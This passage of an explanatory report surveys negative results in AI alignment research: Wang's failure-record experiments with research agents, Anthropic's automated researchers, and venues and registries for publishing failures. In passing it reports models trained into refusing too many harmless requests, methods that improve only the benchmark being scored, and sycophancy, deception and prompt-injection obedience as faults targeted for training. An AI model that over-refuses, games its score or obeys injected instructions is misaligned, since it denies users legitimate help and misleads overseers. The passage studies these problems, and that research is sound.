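The gap measures false successes, not unpublished failures, despite its name. A field that published only its real successes would have a gap of zero, but an AI system that read all its papers would have no information about the field's failed approaches.

Chauhan also argues that an AI system makes the bias worse by retrieving positive papers more readily than negative ones, summarising them too confidently, and favouring confident claims when it reviews its own output. Chauhan assigns these three stages multipliers of 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2, for a product of 2.18. The multipliers are assumptions informed by related findings, including the TESS study, and not measurements of any working system. With lower assumed values, the product is 1.52.

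The paper also uses the symbol A_Δ for two quantities: the product of the multipliers (2.18), and later that product times the gap (0.56 × 2.18 = 1.22). The second figure can't be an enlarged gap, because a difference between two shares can't exceed 1. Chauhan calls it an index but gives no scale for interpreting it.

The general worry is still plausible. One of Chauhan's examples is ego depletion, the theory that using self-control temporarily exhausts it. A large preregistered study found little support for the theory, but a system that retrieved only the earlier papers could propose it as a promising line of research. In alignment, a system might do the same with contrast-consistent search (CCS) if it read the original paper and none of the criticism. Existing literature strongly influences what automated researchers try. When Chen and colleagues asked theirs to reduce sycophancy, which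 is telling users what they want to hear, 98% of the methods followed the approach of one 2023 paper.

### Giving agents records of failure

Wang (2026), in *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch*, tested whether records of failure help AI agents with later work. The agents simulated a system of two linked equations, one for a current and one for a wave, and the simulation is hard to keep numerically stable. They first tested methods on this system and simpler related ones, and the results went into a shared bank of 15 success records and 43 failure records. A failure record lists what an agent tried, the kind of failure, how widely the failure applies and what to try instead.

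New agents then attempted three simulation tasks, with up to three rounds per task. Before each experiment, an agent with access to the bank had to say which records it was following or rejecting, and why.

| Records available | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 3 |
| Successes only | 1 of 3 |
| Failures only | 3 of 3 |
| Both | 3 of 3 |

This is a tiny sample. Agents with only one kind of record succeeded in four of six attempts, including all three with failure records. If the kind of record made no difference, those three would still all be among the four successes one time in five.

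The comparison was also uneven because there were almost three times as many failure records as success records. One failure record also included a setting that had worked on exactly the same starting conditions as one of the three tasks. The setting was for viscosity, a kind of artificial friction that steadies the simulation. The agent adopted it and solved the task. In another task, an agent with only success records concluded that the wave really does break up. The automatic check marked this as a failure, which Wang calls a "physics-honest fail", so passing the check does not always mean better science.

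Wang ran a larger test on 38 scientific coding tasks. The agents solved 12 on the first attempt, and fresh agents that knew nothing of the earlier failures also solved 12. Giving agents one failure record raised the total to 14. Agents that saw the raw code and output from their earlier attempts solved 17 within three rounds. A single record distilled from three failed rounds brought the total to 18, one more than with the raw code and output, but this method allowed a fourth attempt.

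A record of earlier failures helped in one task, which was to predict one person's brain signals from another's. Three attempts in a row used neural networks and ran out of time. The record included their shared cause, too much computation for the processor, and a suggestion to use simple linear regression. The next agent tried that and passed. An agent that saw only the last error message might have kept shrinking the network.

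A record of a single failure is only about 300 tokens long, but writing one took about 19,000, roughly as many as another attempt at the task. A record therefore has to help more than once to save more tokens than it took to write. Wang did find some use for the simulation records on a different pair of equations. Agents with a bank of earlier records solved two of four tasks and agents without one solved none, but that bank included successes as well as failures.

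Lee proposes testing the effects of success and failure records separately on a much larger sample. Language models would predict the outcomes of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials after seeing related successes, related failures, both or neither. Lee expects worse predictions from models that see only successes than from models that see neither. Wang's result with success records shows no sign of such harm, although solving a task is different from predicting whether it will succeed.

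### What Anthropic disclosed about failed methods

Anthropic's automated researchers kept fuller records of their failures than most people do. They looked for training methods to reduce ten faults, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. Before each training run, an agent wrote a "mini-paper" describing its method, data and settings. The system then froze the text, in effect a preregistration, so the agent could not change its reasoning after seeing the score. Each result and its code went to a forum that the other agents could read.

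Chen and colleagues analysed 1,601 methods, but outside readers get mostly totals. The paper's charts show how the methods scored and which ones damaged a model's general abilities, but they do not identify individual failed methods. The paper prints the mini-papers for the best human and best automated methods against deception, along with a shortened example for sycophancy that has no score. It describes its linked repository as containing code and benchmarks. People also submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. For three of those faults, no idea scored above zero without damaging the model's abilities, but the paper prints only one of the 30 ideas in full.

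The most useful failures it reports concern whole groups of methods. In one search on sycophancy, the team limited agents to training the model to copy example answers. The best of more than 150 methods closed 4.5% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score, compared with 26.4% when agents could use any kind of training. Allowing agents to also train the model to match the output probabilities of another version of itself raised the result to 18.7%. This negative result has a clear scope, but it rests on one run of each kind, one fault and one small model.

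Another group of methods worked only on the benchmark whose score the agents were trying to improve. For prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. It closed 2.0% of the gap on a second benchmark and −11.9% on a third, where the model did worse than before training.

The failure easiest to mistake for success came from a larger test on a 32-billion-parameter model, where agents tried to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once. The best acceptable method scored 21.61. A rejected method scored 48.02, but it made the model refuse too many harmless requests, as did every method that scored between the two. Of the 73 methods that the team's checks rejected, 69 failed the check for excessive refusals. Without that check, a researcher could have published any of the scores above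 21.61 as a breakthrough.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the shared forum helped. On sycophancy, five agents closed 23.3% of the gap with the forum and 17.1% without it. But each figure comes from one run, and the team says repeated runs under the same conditions differ by more than these two figures do. The forum also shared successes and working code, so the test couldn't isolate the effect of sharing failures.

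Sharing results may also narrow the search, much as a published failure can deter teams that would have succeeded. When the team gave five agents five different human ideas for preventing jailbreaks, the extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods. In two separate runs, agents could test only ideas that another model rated as surprising, and the scores matched or beat those of the ordinary runs. In a conversational audit, the resulting method was much safer than the ordinary one on power seeking but worse on sycophancy, so the usual search had probably missed at least one good idea.

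The mini-papers already exist, so publishing them with their results would take far less time than the month of writing in the worked example. Many would be near-duplicates, and Lee's warning about a flood of careless reports would apply unless readers could search them easily. Readers would also need the score on each benchmark, because the agents' overall score is a geometric mean, which multiplies the improvements on all the benchmarks before taking a root. A method that closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and does nothing on a third therefore scores zero, though it would interest someone who cared only about the first two.

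## Venues and formats for negative results

Anthropic's automated researchers recorded their failures because the system required them to write a mini-paper before every run. People usually decide whether to write up a project after it has failed, when they have little reason to do so. Some existing formats make the decision easier because they require less writing or come with an assurance to authors that reviewers will not count the result against them. Some proposals would have researchers commit to publishing before they know the result.

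### Laboratory updates and forum posts

Google DeepMind's interpretability team modelled its progress updates on the monthly ones from Anthropic's interpretability team. The first, in 2024, contained short reports on work that seemed interesting but fell below the team's standard for a paper. A brief post summarises each report and a much longer one gives the details, so readers can go straight to the part they need.

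That update covers seven topics. For three of them, the main finding is that something did not work or was not worth adopting. Results for a fourth, on steering vectors, are mixed, and the other three are ordinary research notes. In one of these, the team had language models describe what the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) respond to, and Gemini found a meaning for a feature the researchers had thought uninterpretable. Collecting results this way lets researchers report a failure that might not justify a separate post.

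The format saves writing time and lowers the risk of embarrassment. Google DeepMind asked readers to treat the reports as they would a colleague's ideas at a lab meeting, and expected to be wrong about some of them. Where possible, the team stated how confident it was in each result and why. This helps readers judge how much a failure counts against a method.

Updates like these cover only what one team is working on. When DeepMind gave SAE research a lower priority in 2025, people still training SAEs could no longer expect the team to report which new training techniques had failed.

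People outside the laboratories can also use LessWrong to publish failures that they expect journals to reject. Nobody seems to have counted how many posts report failures. The founders of a new alignment journal say that work on forums rarely gets deep expert review unless it is among the most popular, though they have a reason to criticize the alternatives to their journal.

### A yearly index of the field

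A failure reported in the middle of a long post is public, but readers may not find it. Arb Research publishes a yearly review of technical AI safety that can help, since it tracks "things which didn't pan out". For the third edition, its staff processed every arXiv paper on alignment, every Alignment Forum post and a year's worth of Twitter, then sorted about 800 links by research agenda. Entries typically explain how the work is supposed to make AI safer and name some of the people doing it.

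The names in Arb's lists may be as useful as the failures. The lists don't record who has tried a particular method, but a newcomer can use them to find people to ask.

The review describes itself as shallow. Its staff are not specialists in most of the subjects and spent about two hours on each entry. They use only public information and concentrate on papers and blog posts instead of shared documents, code repositories and Discord servers. They say they mostly capture work that would already make a paper. The review will therefore miss any method that a team tried and dropped without posting anything.

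### Workshops for negative results

Large machine-learning conferences host one-day workshops with their own calls for papers, some of which are specifically for reports of failures. Gencoglu and colleagues mentioned the First Workshop on Negative Results in Computer Vision, held in 2017, and hoped more would follow. Two later workshop series have lasted longer.

One is I Can't Believe It's Not Better, usually shortened to ICBINB. In 2020 its organisers invited papers on unexpected failures of new approaches. They preferred authors to explain why a method had failed, but did not insist on it if the paper showed why the result mattered. For the workshop at the ICLR conference in April 2026, ICBINB asked for four things:

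- a precisely stated problem, with the assumptions, the measure of success and the improvement the authors wanted;
- a solution from earlier literature, and the conditions under which it should work;
- the negative outcome, with numbers, error bars and details of the data and computing budget;
- an investigation, and ideally an answer, as to why the method did not work as promised.

DeepMind's test of SAEs on harmful requests would have met all four, but BorisTheBrave's search for a helix in multiplication would have failed the last. The organisers accommodated such cases by accepting "tiny papers" of at most two pages, which only had to describe a challenge for language models and the negative outcome. Ordinary submissions could be up to four pages.

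The workshop mainly helps authors who expect a rejection or don't know where to submit a negative result. It also offers some credit, with an award each for the most surprising negative result and the best-explained paper. The 2026 call listed alignment as a topic, with failures of safety training as an example. Authors could choose a non-archival track, which left them free to submit a fuller version elsewhere.

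These venues publish few papers. PMLR's *Proceedings on "I Can't Believe It's Not Better"* (2025) contains 14, including one on the robustness of language models that judge whether other models' outputs are safe. The programme of ICLR's *I Can't Believe It's Not Better* (2026) lists 36. The 2025 volume could omit papers that were presented but not archived, so the difference may not reflect growth. The 36 papers in 2026 amount to about one for every 550 submissions to that year's main conference.

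The theme also changes from one workshop to the next. It was applied deep learning in 2025 and large language models in April 2026. The next workshop, NeurIPS's *I Can't Believe It's Not Better (ICBINB)* (2026), is on 11 December, with about 30 papers on failures of AI in biology. A fellow whose steering method failed in February would have missed the April workshop's 31 January deadline, and the paper would not have fit the December workshop's theme.

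The other series covers language processing. The ACL Anthology, an online archive of papers in that field, counts 118 papers from six workshops between 2020 and 2025 on its page for the series, *Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP*. The count for 2025 is 17, but *The Sixth Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP* (2025), edited by Drozd, Sedoc and colleagues, has 16. The archive probably counts each volume's front matter as a paper, in which case the true total would be 112. The largest count was 26, in 2022, so the series has not grown along with the field.

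The organisers of the Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP planned its seventh meeting for late October 2026 in Budapest, alongside the EMNLP conference. They will consider reports of failed approaches that many practitioners would have thought reasonable to try, provided the report includes some explanation of the failure. They also want simple baselines that perform suspiciously well, and evidence that a published gain disappears with a different random seed. The 2025 programme included an interpretability paper by Mondal and colleagues, who found that language-specific neurons do not help a model transfer what it has learned from one language to another.

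For 2026 the organisers asked authors to nominate the work that reported the original positive result, to set up joint discussions. If the original researchers attend, they can point out a wrong setting or admit that their method is fragile. Either would help readers decide whether the failure was a false negative. The original researchers may decline, especially if they expect a public argument.

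Researchers still have to write a paper for a workshop, and travel can add expense. ICBINB held its April meeting in person in Rio de Janeiro. The Insights workshop allows people to present online, but at least one author of each paper has to register. Workshop papers tend to count for less than conference papers when researchers apply for jobs, although both workshop series have published proceedings that others can cite.

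### Journals that accept negative results

Journals that are not devoted to negative results can also publish them. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), which began in 2022 and takes submissions all year, asks reviewers whether the evidence supports a paper's claims and whether some of the journal's readers would be interested. Authors do not have to beat the best existing method, so a careful test in which a new probe performed worse than its baseline could meet both criteria. But they still have to write a full paper and answer reviewers, so TMLR is of little use to someone with a failed four-hour experiment. The journal does not sort its papers by outcome, and there is no ready count of the negative ones.

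BioMed Central started the *Journal of Negative Results in BioMedicine* in 2002 and closed it in 2017, saying that other journals had become willing to publish null results. This reason can't fully explain the closure, because many researchers in a later Springer Nature survey still did not know where to send null results.

A journal of negative results probably struggles regardless of what other journals do. Researchers read by subject, and someone who studies malaria has little reason to read a journal with one malaria paper among 30 on other diseases. The most important negative results, such as those that overturn a famous claim, can get into better-known journals, which leaves the negative-results journal with the less interesting ones. Its reputation then suffers, and authors have even less reason to submit. A journal for failed alignment experiments would have the advantage of a narrower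 subject, but ordinary venues would still take the best papers.

The Alignment Journal covers the whole field, or at least its theoretical side. Its founders write that negative results are in scope and that they "would like more of them". Their examples are impossibility theorems, counterexamples to claimed guarantees, refutations of published results, and failed attempts to formalise an idea, where the author can state why they failed. In September 2026 the founders announced eight senior editors and began inviting selected authors to submit. They planned to open submissions to everyone in October.

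Farquhar and colleagues' proofs about contrast-consistent search (CCS) are close to an ideal case because they hold for any model. A detailed account of why one of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's mathematical approaches failed would also fit.

The editors want claims that would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark were deleted, and most known failures in alignment research are not of this kind. They will decline interpretability findings that make no formal claim about what such findings can establish, and training techniques that have no underlying principle and are judged mainly by performance. They would reject DeepMind's report on ghost grads, but might review the study of SAE probes on 113 datasets if it were rewritten as a test of a general claim about SAEs.

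To be accepted, a paper must also be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now. For work that might merely be useful someday, the editors recommend arXiv or a journal that judges only correctness. When the founders first described the project, they said they had no plans yet to publish replications of empirical work.

With few exceptions, the journal requires authors to post their paper on arXiv or a similar server before submitting it. A paper reporting a negative result therefore stays public even if the journal rejects it.

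The Alignment Journal is also trying to improve its reviews. In tentative plans from April 2026, it proposed paying each reviewer $100 plus $20 a page, doubling this for an excellent review, and adding $100 for each week the review arrived before a four-week deadline. One reviewer would receive a further $300 to write a "reviewer abstract", a public summary of the paper's strengths, weaknesses and caveats. For a 20-page paper, an ordinary review delivered a week early would earn $600, and an excellent one delivered two weeks early, with the abstract, would earn $1,500. The founders expected to spend about $3,000 per paper.

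The founders had already tried a cheaper version for the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 conference, at about $850 per paper. Reviewers sent their first reports promptly but were slower to answer authors after the conference. The founders could not tell whether the first reports were prompt because of the money or the conference deadline.

For a negative result, the reviewer abstract could be more useful than the acceptance decision. In it, an expert who has checked the code and the baseline can tell readers how likely the experiment was to succeed if the method worked.

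### Registered reports

Even journals that welcome negative results receive only the ones that researchers decide to write up. With a registered report, the journal decides whether to publish before the experiment begins. The authors submit their question, hypothesis, methods and planned analysis, and reviewers can ask for changes. If the journal accepts the plan, it promises to publish the paper whatever the result. The authors then run the experiment and write it up, and the reviewers check that the authors followed the plan and that the data support the conclusions.

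Psychology journals publish registered reports. Gencoglu and colleagues proposed much the same procedure for machine learning in 2019, though they did not think it would suit every paper, mostly because good reviewers are scarce. Workshops at NeurIPS tried it in 2020 and 2021.

Reviewing the plan can also make a failure more informative. In the deepfake study described earlier, a reviewer who compared the training recipes might have noticed the detector's low learning rate before anyone ran the experiment.

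When the Alignment Journal's founders first announced their plans, a reader asked whether they would accept papers on the basis of their experimental design. One founder replied that this was probably a low priority, though the editors would decide. He or she expected publication bias to affect theoretical work less than experimental psychology, and compared the proposal to preregistering numerical mathematics. Another reader thought registered reports could be worthwhile for expensive computational experiments, and mentioned accusations that safety researchers pick out the most alarming examples of misbehaviour. The founder agreed that selective reporting was a problem, but said that only compulsory preregistration would stop it, and that authors could avoid this requirement by submitting to a journal without it.

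The reply is only partly convincing. Mathematicians also abandon attempts without telling anyone, as the journal implicitly accepts by asking for failed formalisations. The journal has since said it welcomes rigorous empirical studies of misalignment in frontier systems, where selective reporting could easily distort the record. An optional registered format would let careful authors show that they had not reported selectively, though it would not prevent selective reporting by others.

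Delay is the more serious obstacle to registered reports. If reviewers take four weeks to assess a plan, the format makes no sense for a probe that someone can train in an afternoon. The review would add a third to a three-month project, and exploratory work often changes direction in less than four weeks. Registered reports suit large experiments with a question fixed in advance, such as a decisive comparison between two monitoring methods that companies already use.

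### A registry for safety experiments

In *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, Aaron Scher considered a field-wide scheme in which researchers would register their protocols in advance. Ideally, a venue that welcomed negative and neutral results would guarantee to publish the findings. Others could then see what people had already tried. Scher also thought automated researchers might one day combine thousands of small studies that no person would have time to read.

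He raised several objections to his own idea. Many of the studies might be poor, and he thought a failure by a team nobody trusts provides almost no evidence. The venue would therefore need a minimum standard, and the experts who could enforce it might have better uses for their time. Some safety work would stay private anyway. Researchers might not want to spend time writing for a venue their colleagues did not respect.

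Hazardous information was another concern. If the registry included dangerous research, more people would notice it, and if it left such research out, a novice might spot the gap. Scher thought this argument proved too much, since it would imply that any clear map of the field is dangerous, and Arb's public review is already such a map. He also worried about researchers who find something dangerous after registering. They should not have to publish it, but others could infer from their silence that they had found something.

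He was unsure how a registry would affect the variety of research. People might follow the projects they saw there, or it might keep them from all trying the same bad idea first. The loss of variety among Anthropic's automated researchers somewhat supports the first possibility, but they could see scores and working code on their forum, while a list of plans without results would give people less to copy.

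Scher concluded that the full scheme did not seem like a very good idea, given its cost and chances of success. He suggested two cheaper measures that might bring some of the benefit. Well-known researchers could publicly encourage others to publish negative results, and funders could offer small grants for writing them up.

His conclusion is reasonable for the scheme he described, but most of the expense comes from reviewing and publishing results. A bare registry could ask only for a name, a date, the method and the model, which would take a few minutes to enter and need no expert review. If an entry had no result after a year, readers could contact the researcher or count the silence as weak evidence against the method. The registry would still need most researchers to take part, and it would not solve the problem of hazardous information. Projects that people abandoned because they got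 a job would also look like failures until somebody asked them why they had stopped.

### Shared platforms and replications

A registry records whole projects, but some useful results are smaller than a project. Lan and colleagues propose a platform where researchers in mechanistic interpretability could post any result or claim, including negative results, partial results and failed replications, and others could comment on it or continue the work. They call this continuous reviewing because it goes on after a paper has passed peer review. They intend the platform to supplement peer review, and compare it to LessWrong with extra functions.

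An example in the platform proposal shows why peer review may not be enough. Two reviewed papers gave conflicting explanations of how a neural network performs the same task. A third paper later found that both were partly right, but that their different methods made the results impossible to compare. On the proposed platform, each claim could have a page with the evidence and arguments on both sides, so a reader of one paper would find the other.

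The platform would keep code and data in repositories and record who contributed to each result, much as GitHub does for software. A researcher could get credit for a replication or a failed approach that would never become a paper, and could build a public portfolio of reviews. Researchers who ran out of time could leave partial results for others to finish. Lan's group also suggests testing different degrees of anonymity, which might help people embarrassed by a failure.

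Under the plan, the system would also trace each claim to the experiments and assumptions it depends on. If someone showed that an assumption was false, the system would mark the claim as doubtful and alert the people following that claim. Readers could also see when several reported failures depended on the same training script. The group suggests that AI agents could do much of the tracing, with people checking for errors.

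Lan and colleagues acknowledge that the platform has no active community yet, and they plan to test the idea, possibly through surveys and workshops. The platform is harder to start than a workshop, which can fill a day with only 20 papers. A discussion site with 20 users has little to offer new ones, and LessWrong already has the readers. Adding pages for particular claims to an existing site might be easier than persuading people to move.

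ARBOR, one of two existing related projects that Lan's group mentions, is an open collaboration from David Bau's interpretability laboratory. People post questions about how reasoning models work, find collaborators and share partial results on a page for each experiment. A page started before the result is known can preserve a record of a project that its author later abandons. However, ARBOR covers only one area, and authors do not have to say how their projects ended.

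Second Look Research aims to produce open-source replications of interpretability and AI safety work and collect them in one place. This gives someone the job of checking published results, which most researchers have little incentive to do. If a replication fails, others can check its code for mistakes. But replicators normally start from published papers, so they will find successes that don't hold up more often than failures that nobody reported. They could also repeat some published failures, in case people gave up on a method too early.

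### How the formats compare

| Format | Obstacle it reduces | Use and status in late 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory updates | Writing time, embarrassment | DeepMind published collections in 2024 and 2025 | Cover only one team's current work |
| Forum posts | Writing time, expected rejection | Open to anyone; no count of failures | Hard to find and to judge |
| Arb's yearly review | Difficulty of finding failures | Three editions; about 800 links in the third | Public work only |
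| ICBINB workshops | Expected rejection, lack of credit | 36 papers in April 2026; next meeting in December | Theme changes each time |
| Insights workshop | Expected rejection, lack of credit | About 112 papers by 2025; next meeting in October | Language processing only |
| TMLR | Expected rejection | Open all year; no count of negative results | Requires a full paper |
| Alignment Journal | Expected rejection, shallow review | By invitation in September; general opening planned for October | Excludes most failed experiments |
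| Registered reports | Decisions based on the result | Established in psychology; tried at two NeurIPS workshops | Too slow for small experiments |
| Scher's registry | Decisions based on the result, hidden attempts | Proposal | Needs most researchers to take part |
| Lan's platform | Lack of credit for small results | Proposal; no active community yet | Needs users to attract users |
| ARBOR | Running out of time | Existing project; no count | One area of interpretability |
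| Second Look Research | Lack of incentive to replicate | Existing project; no count | Starts from published papers |
| Write-up grants | Cost of the author's time | Scher's suggestion; no count | Could reward trivial failures |

Most established formats help researchers who expect reviewers to reject a negative result, but in other sciences most unpublished failures are never submitted for review. Forum posts and laboratory updates require less writing but provide no funding for it.

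Small grants would cover the work of writing up negative results. At $150 an hour, the rate for human researchers in Anthropic's study, eight hours of writing costs $1,200. A review at $200, the ODYSSEY rate for a useful one, brings the total to $1,400. The Alignment Journal expects to spend $3,000 on reviewing one paper, which is enough to fund two write-ups of failed approaches, each with an outside review.

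A funder would have to choose carefully which failures to pay for. If a grant exceeds the cost of an experiment, people could run hasty experiments just to collect the money. Paying only for projects that began before the scheme was announced would prevent this at first, but those projects would run out. A fellowship programme could instead pay for failures among the projects it had already approved. It could give priority to ideas that several applicants had proposed independently, because others are most likely to repeat those.

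Money would not help researchers whose employer forbids them to publish. The company could still list the method and model in a public registry without giving the result, or let its staff answer outsiders who ask whether an idea is worth trying.
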